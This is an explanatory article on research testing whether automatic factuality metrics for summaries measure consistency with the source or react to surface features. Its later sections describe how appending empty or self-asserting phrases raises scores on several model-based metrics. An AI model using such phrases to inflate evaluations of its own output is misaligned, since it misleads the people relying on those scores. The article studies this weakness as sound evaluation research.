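# Sanjana Ramprasad and Byron Wallace on whether automatic factuality metrics measure factuality

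## What factuality metrics do and why Ramprasad and Wallace tested them

A factuality metric automatically scores how well a source document supports a text generated from it, usually a summary. Researchers use these scores to compare summarization systems and to find hallucinations, meaning content that the source contradicts or does not support. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) asked whether six of these metrics measure that support or mostly react to surface features, such as word overlap, that tend to go with it. They found that most of the metrics measure it only in part. All six perform worse where surface features are misleading, and adding an empty phrase to a summary raises its score on several of them. A prompted language model was the most robust, although it sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the source.

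Sanjana Ramprasad and Byron Wallace, both of Northeastern University, posted *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* as a preprint in November 2024. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS lists it among its 2025 papers. The revised version of November 2025 differs from the preprint in its experiments and emphasis.

### Consistency and truth

"Factuality" in the paper's title refers to factual consistency, meaning whether the source supports everything the generated text says. A summary can be inconsistent even if everything in it is true. For example, a summary of a news story about a flood in Lyon is inconsistent if it says that Paris is the capital of France and the story never mentions this. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call such a summary "accurate but inconsistent". A summary can also be consistent but false if it faithfully repeats a mistake in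 the article.

Laban and colleagues treated every unsupported addition as an error, partly because earlier work had found that what summarizers added was mostly wrong. In some uses, though, summaries should add helpful information. In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied plain-language summaries of medical trials, one of which explained whiplash as an injury that comes from a hard jerk of the head. This explanation wasn't in the trial report, but the medical reviewers accepted it as correct. A strict consistency metric could still mark it down.

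### Why counting shared words is not enough

ROUGE, long the standard score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

Wallace works on summaries of clinical trials, where it is easy to see what ROUGE misses. Suppose the reference reads "The drug reduced 30-day mortality compared with placebo." A summary that replaces "reduced" with "increased" reverses the finding but keeps seven of the eight words and five of the seven pairs of adjacent words. A correct paraphrase, "Fewer patients died within a month on the drug than on placebo," keeps only three of the words and one of the pairs, so ROUGE would rank it far below the false summary.

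ROUGE correlates weakly with expert ratings of consistency on real summaries, too. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, tested ROUGE-1 on news summaries and found a correlation of 0.18 with eleven reference summaries and 0.11 with one, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

### How the six metrics produce a score

All six metrics do without a human-written reference and compare the summary with the source itself.

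**QuestEval** picks out the names and nouns in the summary, and a language model writes a question for each, with that name or noun as the answer. Another model answers the same questions from the source. QuestEval scores each answer by the words it shares with the original name or noun, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match, and the average over all questions is the precision *P*. For the recall *R*, QuestEval draws questions from the source and estimates how likely the summary is to contain an answer to each, optionally giving more weight to questions about important content. The final score is the harmonic mean of *P* and *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

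QuestEval therefore averages over questions and doesn't score individual sentences. It also measures more than consistency, because recall rises with coverage. A summary with no errors (*P* = 1) that covers little of its source (*R* = 0.4) scores 0.57. In the tests by Scialom and colleagues, precision alone correlated at 0.465 with the experts' consistency ratings, while the full score correlated at 0.42.

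**SummaC-Conv** builds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, and they do badly with whole documents. Laban and colleagues show a case in which such a model gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the last of the summary's three sentences. They instead split both texts into sentences and computed an entailment probability for every pair. The highest probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the low score identified the unsupported sentence.

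A simple variant called SummaC-ZS averages the three best matches, for a score of 0.67. SummaC-Conv instead uses all the pair scores for each summary sentence. It sorts them into a histogram with 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the histogram into one number. The final score is the average of these numbers over the summary's sentences.

Because SummaC-ZS averages over sentences, adding a fourth sentence with a best match of 0.99 to the example raises the score from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the unsupported sentence is still there.

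**UniEval**, introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022), gives T5, a Google language model, a yes-or-no question about the summary. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". To measure consistency, UniEval scores each sentence and averages the results. Large collections of human scores did not exist, so Zhong and colleagues used rules to create their training data. They took human-written summaries as consistent examples and made inconsistent ones by replacing names, changing numbers, inserting antonyms or cutting parts of sentences.

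**AlignScore** uses a smaller language model, RoBERTa, which its developers trained on 4.7 million examples from tasks such as inference, question answering and fact verification. According to Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) in *MiniCheck*, it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 words, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages those scores. It therefore has the same side effect as SummaC.

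Tang, Laban and Durrett built **MiniCheck**, which takes a document and one sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. They argued that existing checkers did poorly on sentences that contain several facts, and on facts that a reader can confirm only by combining several sentences of the source. To train a model on such cases, they had GPT-4 write documents in which two sentences together supported a fact, then versions missing one of the two. They trained the model on 14,000 synthetic examples of this and a related kind, plus 21,000 from an existing inference dataset.

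Tang, Laban and Durrett judge each sentence separately and give no rule for combining the results into one score for a summary. Ramprasad and Wallace do not give one either, but in one of their examples, two pieces of text that score 0.005 and 0.98 separately score 0.49 together, which is consistent with a plain average.

**ChatGPT-DA** (short for "direct assessment") is an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted to score texts. Its prompt comes from *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) and contains the article, the summary and an instruction to score consistency from 0 to 100. A few simple rules then extract the score from the model's reply. The model scores the summary as a whole, so there are no sentence scores to combine. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ramprasad and Wallace ran the prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

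Wang and colleagues found that results depend on how the prompt is worded. In their own prompt, they told the model to consider whether the summary reproduces all facts accurately and "does not make up untrue information". The word "untrue" invites the model to judge whether a claim is true in the real world, whereas "unsupported" would have limited it to checking the claim against the article.

### How researchers validate a metric

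The usual way to validate a metric is to compare its scores with labels from people who have read both texts. One common measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent texts and the share of inconsistent texts that the metric classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. On a benchmark that Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled, MiniCheck reached 74.7%, AlignScore 70.4% and SummaC-Conv 62.1%. These figures depend on the cutoff score used to separate consistent from inconsistent texts. When the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each dataset, SummaC-Conv rose to 71.3%.

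Ramprasad and Wallace report the AUC (area under the curve), which needs no such line. It is the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. If two consistent summaries score 0.9 and 0.6, and two inconsistent ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four consistent-inconsistent pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect metric gets 1.

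A high AUC shows that a metric's scores correlate with the labels in a particular collection of texts, but not why. In a collection where the consistent summaries mostly copy from the source and the inconsistent ones mostly rephrase it, a program that measured only copying would get a high AUC without checking a single claim. It would fail on a careful paraphrase, or on a copied sentence with one number changed. To learn what the metrics respond to, Ramprasad and Wallace looked at cases where surface features mislead, and also changed one property of a text at a time to see how the score changed.

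Ramprasad and Wallace drew their texts from five human-labeled benchmarks, most of which combine several older datasets. The collection covers both recent LLMs and earlier summarizers trained specifically for the task, because their errors differ. Ramprasad and Wallace used the development data to build the surface-feature test, and no dataset appears in both the development and test portions.

| Benchmark | Texts | Written by | Use |
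|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | Summaries of news stories, from nine datasets | Earlier summarizers | Development |
| GenAudit | Summaries of news, Reddit posts and clinical texts, with human corrections | LLMs | News for development, the rest for testing |
| LLM-AggreFact | Statements to check against documents, among them meeting summaries and answers to search queries | Mostly LLMs | Testing |
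| FacEval | Summaries of dialogues | Earlier summarizers | Testing |
| LLM-dialogue | Summaries of dialogues | LLMs | Testing |

### The authors' route to the question

Wallace's interest in the problem began with medicine. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) examined whether neural networks could summarize the evidence from randomized controlled trials (RCTs), focusing especially on factuality. In *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials*, Ramprasad and Marshall (2023) presented a prototype that searches for trials of a given treatment and summarizes the most relevant ones. The summaries were fluent and on topic but tended to contain unsupported statements, so the developers judged the system unfit for medical use.

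Automatic metrics would be an inexpensive way to catch such statements if they worked. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023), which Wallace co-authored, compared metrics with human judgements of summaries for medical literature reviews. In many cases the metrics ranked the summarization systems in roughly the opposite order from the human judges.

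The next study, *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), looked at consistency in particular. The researchers had two language models summarize 50 texts each from news, US legislative bills and medical research. Linguists, attorneys and doctors marked the inconsistent sentences, at a cost of about $3,000. The researchers then checked four metrics against these labels, including QAFactEval, which is also based on questions and answers. They also measured copying as the share of each summary's three-word sequences that occur in the source. The table gives the rank correlations with the experts' labels.

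| | News | Bills | Medical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Share of copied three-word sequences | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The metrics did much worse outside news, the field most benchmarks cover. Ramprasad and colleagues caution that the medical summaries contained few errors, which makes the figures in that column unreliable. In all three fields, a simple count of copied word sequences (bottom row), which ignores meaning, followed the experts' labels slightly more closely than any of the four metrics. The gaps and the sample were small, but the metrics showed no visible advantage over the simple count.

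FactPICO, on which Wallace also worked, made the comparison on individual medical summaries. Three language models (GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca) each rewrote 115 trial abstracts in plain language, producing 345 summaries. Two advanced medical students rated how accurately each summary conveyed the patients, the treatment, the comparison group, the outcomes and the findings. Some of the errors were subtle. For example, Llama-2 summarized a study of whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats by stating that the medicine can help prevent weak bones in diabetes.

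The existing metrics agreed poorly with these ratings. The rank correlation with a summary's average rating was 0.29 for QuestEval and 0.24 for AlignScore, compared with 0.475 for GPT-4 as a judge. Joseph and colleagues did find that the metrics tracked the quality of whole systems, but ranking only three systems is an easy test. Alpaca, the system with the best expert ratings, also copied by far the most from the abstracts, so a metric that only rewarded copying would have ranked it first too.

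## Checking whether surface features are enough

Ramprasad and Wallace built a program that uses only the surface features of a text and compared it with the six metrics. When the program does about as well as a metric, that metric's good result doesn't prove that it checks claims.

### Six features and a small network

The program receives six numbers for each pair of source and summary:

- **ROUGE-2 overlap**: the ROUGE-2 score (shared word pairs), computed against the source instead of a reference summary.
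- **Entity overlap**: the share of the summary's entities, such as people and places, that also occur in the source.
- **Sentence similarity**: BERT, a Google language model, turns every sentence into a list of numbers. Each summary sentence gets a score for its closeness to the most similar source sentence, and the feature is the average of these scores.
- **Word novelty**: the share of the summary's words that do not occur in the source.
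- **Sentence novelty**: the share of its sentences that do not occur in the source.
- **Length ratio**: the number of words in the source divided by the number in the summary.

Sentence similarity is the least superficial of the six features, because BERT embeddings carry some information about meaning. But they are a poor guide to consistency, since a sentence and its negation often have similar embeddings.

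Ramprasad and Wallace trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units to predict the human labels from these numbers. A network of that size has about 5,800 adjustable weights, while the language models inside AlignScore and MiniCheck have hundreds of millions.

The training and test texts came from different datasets, so the network could not benefit from quirks specific to its training data. In the 2025 version, it was trained only on news summaries and then tested on other kinds of text as well.

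### What the preprint found

In the 2024 preprint, Ramprasad and Wallace compared the network's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) with those of the six metrics. They reported results separately for document summaries, dialogue summaries, and query-focused summaries, which answer a particular question about the source.

| | Documents | Query-focused | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.581 |
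| SummaC-Conv | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.531 |
| UniEval | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.641 |
| MiniCheck | 0.864 | 0.900 | 0.742 |
| AlignScore | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.744 |
| ChatGPT-DA | 0.855 | 0.905 | 0.695 |
| Surface-feature network | 0.764 | 0.841 | 0.640 |

Ramprasad and Wallace describe the network as comparable to QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on documents and query-focused summaries, and as better than all three on dialogue. The figures are slightly less favourable, since the network trails all three by 0.03 to 0.05 on documents. On dialogue it beats QuestEval and SummaC-Conv but only ties with UniEval, and SummaC-Conv's performance there is close to chance.

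MiniCheck, AlignScore and ChatGPT-DA clearly outperform the network in every setting. On documents, AlignScore ranks an inconsistent summary above a consistent one 13% of the time, compared with 24% for the network. The six features therefore don't capture everything these three metrics respond to.

The network also had an advantage, because it learned from human judgements of real summaries, whereas UniEval and MiniCheck learned at least partly from artificial examples. Ramprasad and Wallace consider the comparison fair because the specialized metrics are trained models too, and they don't propose the network as a metric. Its results show how well surface features can predict human judgements on these benchmarks when a model is trained to weight them for that purpose, but not whether QuestEval or SummaC-Conv uses those features.

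### Predicting the metrics' own scores

Ramprasad and Wallace trained the same kind of network to predict each metric's scores instead of the human labels, to learn more about what affects those scores. On the test texts, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.66 for SummaC-Conv, 0.56 for MiniCheck, 0.55 for AlignScore, 0.52 for QuestEval, 0.46 for ChatGPT-DA and 0.41 for UniEval.

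Ramprasad and Wallace call these correlations moderate to strong, but add that the correlations show only that the metrics may rely on surface features. They are right to be cautious. Consistent summaries tend to share more words and names with their sources, so even a perfect metric would correlate with these features.

The AUC table gives an idea of how large this correlation would be for a perfect metric, which scores every consistent text 1 and every inconsistent text 0. These scores match the correct labels, so training a network to predict them is the same as training it to predict the labels. If half the texts are consistent, the rank correlation between the network's predictions and the perfect scores is √3 × (AUC − 0.5). Using the network's AUCs, the correlations are 0.46 for documents, 0.59 for query-focused summaries and 0.24 for dialogue.

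The comparison is rough, since real metrics give graded scores. Still, only one of the six reported correlations, SummaC-Conv's, is higher than the 0.59 that a perfect metric could reach on query-focused summaries. Correlations of this size are weak evidence that a metric is faulty. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore edited summaries to test directly what causes the scores to change.

### Easy, medium and hard examples

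In the 2025 version, Ramprasad and Wallace instead used the network to sort the benchmark texts into easy, medium and hard, according to whether its prediction matched the human label and how confident it was. Easy texts are those where surface features are enough to get the right answer. Hard texts are those where the network was confidently wrong, and medium texts fall in between.

A false summary that copies its source but replaces "reduced" with "increased" is likely to end up in the hard group, and so is a correct paraphrase that shares few words with the source. The network will tend to score the false summary higher.

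All six metrics had a substantially lower AUC on hard texts than on easy ones. The specialized metrics did best on easy texts. UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA held up better on hard texts than QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and AlignScore. Wallace presents this form of the test in his 2026 slides, *Evaluating AI systems*.

When Ramprasad and Wallace changed the test, they also changed the paper's emphasis. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that a model using only shallow features is "reasonably competitive" with the metrics. In the 2025 abstract, they dropped that comparison and instead reported that the metrics perform worse on hard texts.

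The two tests give different results for AlignScore, which had the highest AUC in all three columns of the preprint's table but is not among the more robust metrics on hard texts. A benchmark with many easy texts can hide this weakness because good results on those texts dominate the overall figure.

### Labelling errors in the hard group

The drop is harder to interpret because the sorting rule concentrates labelling errors in the hard group. A text counts as hard when the network's output differs from the human label, which can happen because the label is wrong.

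This example leaves out the confidence rule. If the network is right about 80 of 100 summaries and the labels are perfect, the easy group has 80 summaries and the hard group has 20. If 5% of the labels are then flipped at random, on average four of the 80 summaries that the network got right will look like mistakes and move to the hard group. One of the 20 that it got wrong will look correct and move to the easy group.

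| | Texts | Mislabelled | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77 | 1 | 1% |
| Hard | 23 | 4 | 17% |

A perfect metric would agree with the labels on 76 of the 77 easy texts but on only 19 of the 23 hard ones. If the label errors fall evenly on both labels and the metric outputs only yes or no, those errors alone would lower its AUC from 0.99 on the easy texts to 0.83 on the hard ones.

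The confidence rule probably makes this worse. A network is usually right more often when it is confident, so the hard group contains fewer genuine mistakes and a larger share of labelling errors. If the network is right on 90% of its confident predictions, the same 5% of flipped labels would make up about a third of the hard group.

Some labels are also debatable without being wrong. A summary may allow two readings, one that the source supports and one that it doesn't, and annotators will label it differently. Such summaries can end up in the hard group for reasons unrelated to a metric's quality.

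So a drop on hard texts doesn't by itself show that a metric relies on surface features. Its AUC on those texts is more informative. The network ranks every consistent summary above every inconsistent one on easy texts and does the reverse on hard texts, so its AUC is 1 on easy texts and 0 on hard ones. A metric that used only these six features in the same way would fall far below 0.5 on hard texts, while one that guessed would stay at 0.5. A metric that stays clearly above 0.5 must be using other information, some of which may well be about meaning.

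All six metrics were tested on the same texts with the same labelling errors, so bad labels can't easily explain why MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA held up better than SummaC-Conv.

A small drop doesn't by itself show that a metric is good, because a metric that gave random scores would have an AUC of 0.5 in every group and no drop at all. This matters for UniEval, which was among the more robust metrics on hard texts but had the lowest AUC of the six on documents in the preprint. The case for MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA is stronger because they combine robustness with good overall results.

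### Evidence from other metrics and datasets

Researchers had found signs of the same problem in older metrics. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, on news summaries from 16 systems. FactCC tests whether the article entails the summary, and DAE checks each grammatical link between words in the summary. For comparison, the researchers used density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article.

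Density agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC did. DAE and FactCC also correlated more strongly with density than with the ratings they were meant to predict.

| | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

This is stronger evidence than the score-predicting network gives. A metric that measured only consistency would correlate with density about as much as the human ratings do, roughly 0.4. DAE's correlation is 0.76, nearly twice that. Noisy human ratings could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very noisy to explain all of it.

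Durmus and colleagues then asked how often each metric picks the more consistent of two summarization systems. Over all pairs, density was right 81% of the time, DAE 80% and FactCC 79%. They repeated the test on systems that copied little but still had human ratings above 4.5 out of 5. Density fell to 40%, and DAE and FactCC to 38% each, below the 50% expected by chance. The systems in this group are close in quality and so hard to rank, but that alone would push accuracy towards 50%, not below it.

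They also tried to remove the dependence on density by training a new metric to recognize consistency while penalizing it for keeping any information that could be used to predict density. On the systems that copied little, it ranked 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 28% for a version of FactCC built on the same language model, Electra. It ranked 85% of all pairs correctly, so the improvement did not reduce accuracy elsewhere. The improvement suggests that reliance on copying caused at least some of the original errors.

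The problem extends beyond summaries. Durmus and colleagues tested metrics of response quality in conversations against two simple measures: the reply's length and its perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. Neither measure takes the conversation into account. On one of three datasets, a combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than every trained metric did. On the other two datasets, a simple measure roughly matched the best trained metric.

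Question-answering metrics such as QuestEval have a related weakness. In *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett traced it to the questions themselves. They tested whether QuestEval and QAFactEval can locate the errors in a summary, and compared them with a trivial rule that marks a noun, number, adjective or pronoun as wrong if it does not occur in the source. The rule located errors better than both metrics on all three datasets. For whole summaries, the question-answering metrics did better than the baselines on one dataset, about equally well on another and worse on the third.

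In one of their examples, a source mentions a collection of matchbox labels, and the summary adds, without support, that the author has been collecting them "for the past 15 years". To check the correct phrase "matchbox labels", the metric generates a question about what the author has been collecting for 15 years. The source has no answer, so the metric marks the correct phrase as an error. On one dataset, 93% of QAFactEval's questions about inconsistent summaries contained unsupported material of this kind, compared with 45% of QuestEval's. Questions written by people did not solve the problem.

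Such a metric can still give the whole summary a suitably low score, because one invented detail spoils the answers to several questions. This fault differs from reliance on word overlap, but it means that a suitable score for the whole summary is no evidence that the individual checks behind it work.

More recent studies found similar patterns on other texts. Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short hotel descriptions that language models wrote from data. Word overlap correlated at 0.63 with human judgements and often did better than more complex methods on data unlike what those methods were built for. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five metrics on 11 datasets for summarization, question answering and text generation from retrieved documents. The metrics were biased against texts that paraphrase heavily or draw on distant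 parts of the source. Reliance on word overlap would produce a bias against paraphrase, which puts systems that reword the source at a disadvantage.

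## Checking how scores respond to corrections, harmless edits and added phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace separated the effects of wording and factual consistency by editing summaries to change one without the other. A sound metric should give a higher score when an edit removes an error and the same score when an edit changes only the wording.

### Corrections of real errors

To test corrections, Ramprasad and Wallace compared summaries that contained errors with their corrected versions, using an existing dataset. Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024), in *GenAudit*, had eight language models summarize news stories, Reddit posts and transcripts of doctor's visits, 30 of each. A fact-checking tool suggested edits to the summaries, and hired annotators accepted or rejected each one. The annotators also looked for errors the tool had missed and fixed them with as few changes as possible. About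 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong, and the tool caught only about 40% of these.

Some errors probably remain in the corrected versions. In a separate test by Krishna and colleagues, people had three minutes to check each summary for planted errors, and they found 62% of the wrong words without the tool and 79% with it. If a correction misses an error, the score should rise only a little.

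Corrections also change surface features. The tool's suggested edits deleted 1.69% of the words in the summaries and added only 0.18%. Deleting an invented name increases the share of the summary's names that occur in the source, so a program that only compared names would also score the corrected version higher. A sound metric has to score corrected summaries higher, but a higher score doesn't prove that the metric checks claims.

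### Edits that should not change the score

Ramprasad and Wallace then had GPT-4 rewrite the same inconsistent summaries without changing their factual content. It paraphrased them, simplified or reordered their sentences, swapped in synonyms, reduced the variety of words, or added negations that preserved the meaning. In another edit, it inserted the source sentence least relevant to the summary. Every version keeps the original error, so none should score higher than the original.

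The preprint gives these results:

| | Correction | Irrelevant source sentence | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Large rise | Smaller rise than for the correction | Marked fall |
| ChatGPT-DA | Large rise | Smaller rise than for the correction | Marked fall |
| AlignScore | Large rise | About the same rise | Fall |
| UniEval | Small rise | About the same rise | Marked fall |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise | Larger rise than for the correction | Fall |
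| QuestEval | No change on average | Clear rise | Fall |

MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA came closest to behaving as a sound metric should, except in how they responded to negation. ChatGPT-DA's scores were also fairly stable under the other edits, while scores from SummaC-Conv and UniEval changed more after harmless edits than after corrections.

The two versions of the paper differ on the weakest metrics. In the preprint, QuestEval scores did not respond to corrections and SummaC-Conv scores rose slightly. In the 2025 version, Ramprasad and Wallace report no rise for SummaC-Conv, so the small rise in the table is not a firm result.

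### The same edits on long documents

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied similar edits to human-written summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. The source documents are too long for most metrics, so for each summary sentence the researchers retrieved the most similar passages, scored the sentence against each one and kept the highest score. They then averaged these scores over the sentences.

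The table shows the average scores for 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. The MiniCheck model here is larger than the one Ramprasad and Wallace used.

| | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
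| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average by more than a quarter and SummaC-Conv's by more than a third, but MiniCheck's hardly changed. Godbole and Jia also found a bias against heavy paraphrase, using texts that nobody had edited for a test, so the evidence for this weakness doesn't depend on GPT-4's rewriting.

Averages can also hide instability. If an edit raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average does not change. Mujahid and colleagues therefore measured how far each score moved in either direction. On the legal summaries, AlignScore's scores changed the most.

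On the science fiction stories, SummaC-Conv's average score stayed at 0.22 or 0.23 under every edit except the added source sentence. Mujahid and colleagues did not test corrections or compare the scores with human judgements, so it is unclear from their results whether SummaC-Conv was robust there or unresponsive.

### Did the negated summaries keep their meaning?

All six metrics gave lower scores to summaries reworded with a negation. Ramprasad and Wallace give an example about the ACT, a US college admission test. The original summary says that the author "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day". The negated version says that the author failed to realize that the test "was not on the day they thought". This version is clumsier but means much the same, so a metric should not penalize it.

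Other negated summaries may not be so faithful. Mujahid and colleagues used a language inference model to compare each edited summary with the original. The average contradiction rate was between 54% and 68% for negated summaries, depending on the dataset, and at most about 5% for any other edit. They warn that this check cannot distinguish a harmless negation from a harmful one. But one of their examples plainly reverses the original summary's claim that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics. The negated version says that they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics".

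A metric should lower its score for that rewrite. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4 a similar instruction and acknowledge that it may have introduced real errors, though they believe this was rare. The drop in scores after negation is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the rise in scores after an irrelevant sentence is added. MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA may be reacting to the word "not", or they may be detecting real changes in meaning. Someone would have to check the negated summaries by hand to find out.

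### Tests that insert errors

Some earlier studies instead added errors to see whether scores fell. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one to three errors into human-written summaries of news stories and dialogues. One metric they tested, FEQA, generates questions from the summary and compares the answers from the summary and the source. On one-sentence BBC summaries, its average score fell from 27.9 with no wrong names to 23.2 with one, 20.1 with two and 15.8 with three. When the errors did not involve names, ROUGE-1 rose instead, from 10.6 with no errors to 10.9 with three.

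FEQA's good result did not hold for real errors. When Gabriel and colleagues labelled the errors in 250 summaries of BBC articles written by a language model, FEQA's scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with the level of error. Inserted errors can be easier to detect than the ones summarizers make, so it is an advantage that the GenAudit pairs start from real errors by language models.

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, built 24 test sets by applying rules to sentences. Some rules inserted errors by replacing words with their antonyms, changing numbers or swapping names. FactCC, an older trained metric, correctly classified 86% of the sentences in one set of news summaries. After the antonym edits, every sentence in the set was inconsistent, but FactCC still accepted 87% of them.

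Chen and colleagues' rules also included harmless edits, such as shortening "Isaiah Washington" to "Isaiah", changing "in 2019" to "two years before 2021", or dropping a clause. Dropping clauses and phrases lowered FactCC's accuracy on the same set by 11 percentage points. Chen and colleagues tested harmless edits before Ramprasad and Wallace did, but did not compare them with corrections of real errors. They checked 50 examples of each kind of edit by hand and found that more than 90% had the right label.

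### Raising scores with empty phrases

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised the scores of inconsistent summaries. This suggested to Ramprasad and Wallace that people could game the metrics, raising scores without making the text more consistent with its source. To find phrases that might do this, they took the top-scoring 20% of summaries for each metric and looked for word pairs that were especially characteristic of them. The top 100 pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they joined into "the document discusses".

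They wrote a second phrase that asserts consistency outright and adapted it to each metric. For AlignScore, it reads "The summary entails the information the document discusses." They scored each phrase alone, in place of a summary, and then at the end of real summaries.

On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did.

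These phrases had little effect on QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA scores. For QuestEval, this may be because its questions come from the source, and an empty phrase answers none of them. ChatGPT-DA does not average sentence scores.

Ramprasad and Wallace compared the gains from added phrases with the difference in score between smaller summarizers, such as Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Gemini. The gains were often larger than that difference, especially on SummaC-Conv and the specially trained metrics. A leaderboard based on one of these metrics could therefore rank a weak system that adds a stock phrase above a better one.

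However, this result depends on how much better the larger models are. Krishna and colleagues found that 2.0% of the words in Mistral-7B's summaries were wrong, compared with 2.5% in GPT-4's. If the larger models were only slightly more consistent, or not at all, a metric should show little difference between them and the smaller ones. The rise of 0.1 to 0.15 is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

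### How much of the rise comes from averaging

Several of the metrics average over sentences, so adding a phrase that scores higher than the summary will raise the summary's score. If a summary has *n* sentences with an average score of *s*, adding a sentence that scores *p* raises a plain average by (*p* − *s*)/(*n* + 1). If the phrase scores 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the summary, the average rises by 0.1 to 0.15 for a one-sentence summary but by at most 0.05 for a five-sentence summary. Many of the benchmark texts are single statements, so averaging could account for much of the reported effect.

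Ramprasad and Wallace include hand-picked examples that allow a closer check. The fourth column gives the average of the two scores before it, which Ramprasad and Wallace do not calculate themselves.

| | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Plain average | Reported score together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
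| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

A plain average matches the reported scores for MiniCheck and UniEval. The added phrase did not change how either metric judged the original claim. In the MiniCheck example, the claim that water has a "structural memory" presumably still scores about 0.005, but the average does not show this low score.

On AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the combined text scores higher than the average of its parts. For that average to reach AlignScore's 0.76, the original sentence would have to score 0.59 instead of 0.33. Punctuation may have contributed, since the sentence ends with a full stop in the combined text but not on its own.

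SummaC-Conv's result would fit a different kind of average, one taken over the log-odds of the scores. The log-odds of a score *x* are ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), a scale that puts scores near 0 or 1 far from the middle. The log-odds of 0.26 and 0.99 are −1.05 and 4.60. Their mean is 1.77, which converts back to a score of 0.86, close to the reported 0.85. If SummaC-Conv averages this way, a sentence with a very high score can outweigh one with a low score, but a single example cannot confirm that it does.

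### Whether an empty phrase deserves a high score

The fragment "the document discusses" contains no unsupported claim, so a score near 1 is defensible, even though the fragment is useless as a summary. The problem is then the averaging, which lets the high score for an empty phrase offset the low score for a false claim.

The second phrase is different because it makes a claim, namely that the summary entails the information in the document. Nothing in a news story or a medical transcript supports a statement about a summary, and when the summary contains an error, the phrase also gives a false assurance. SummaC-Conv scored the phrase at 0.99 and AlignScore scored it at 0.93, and both scores are wrong even before any averaging.

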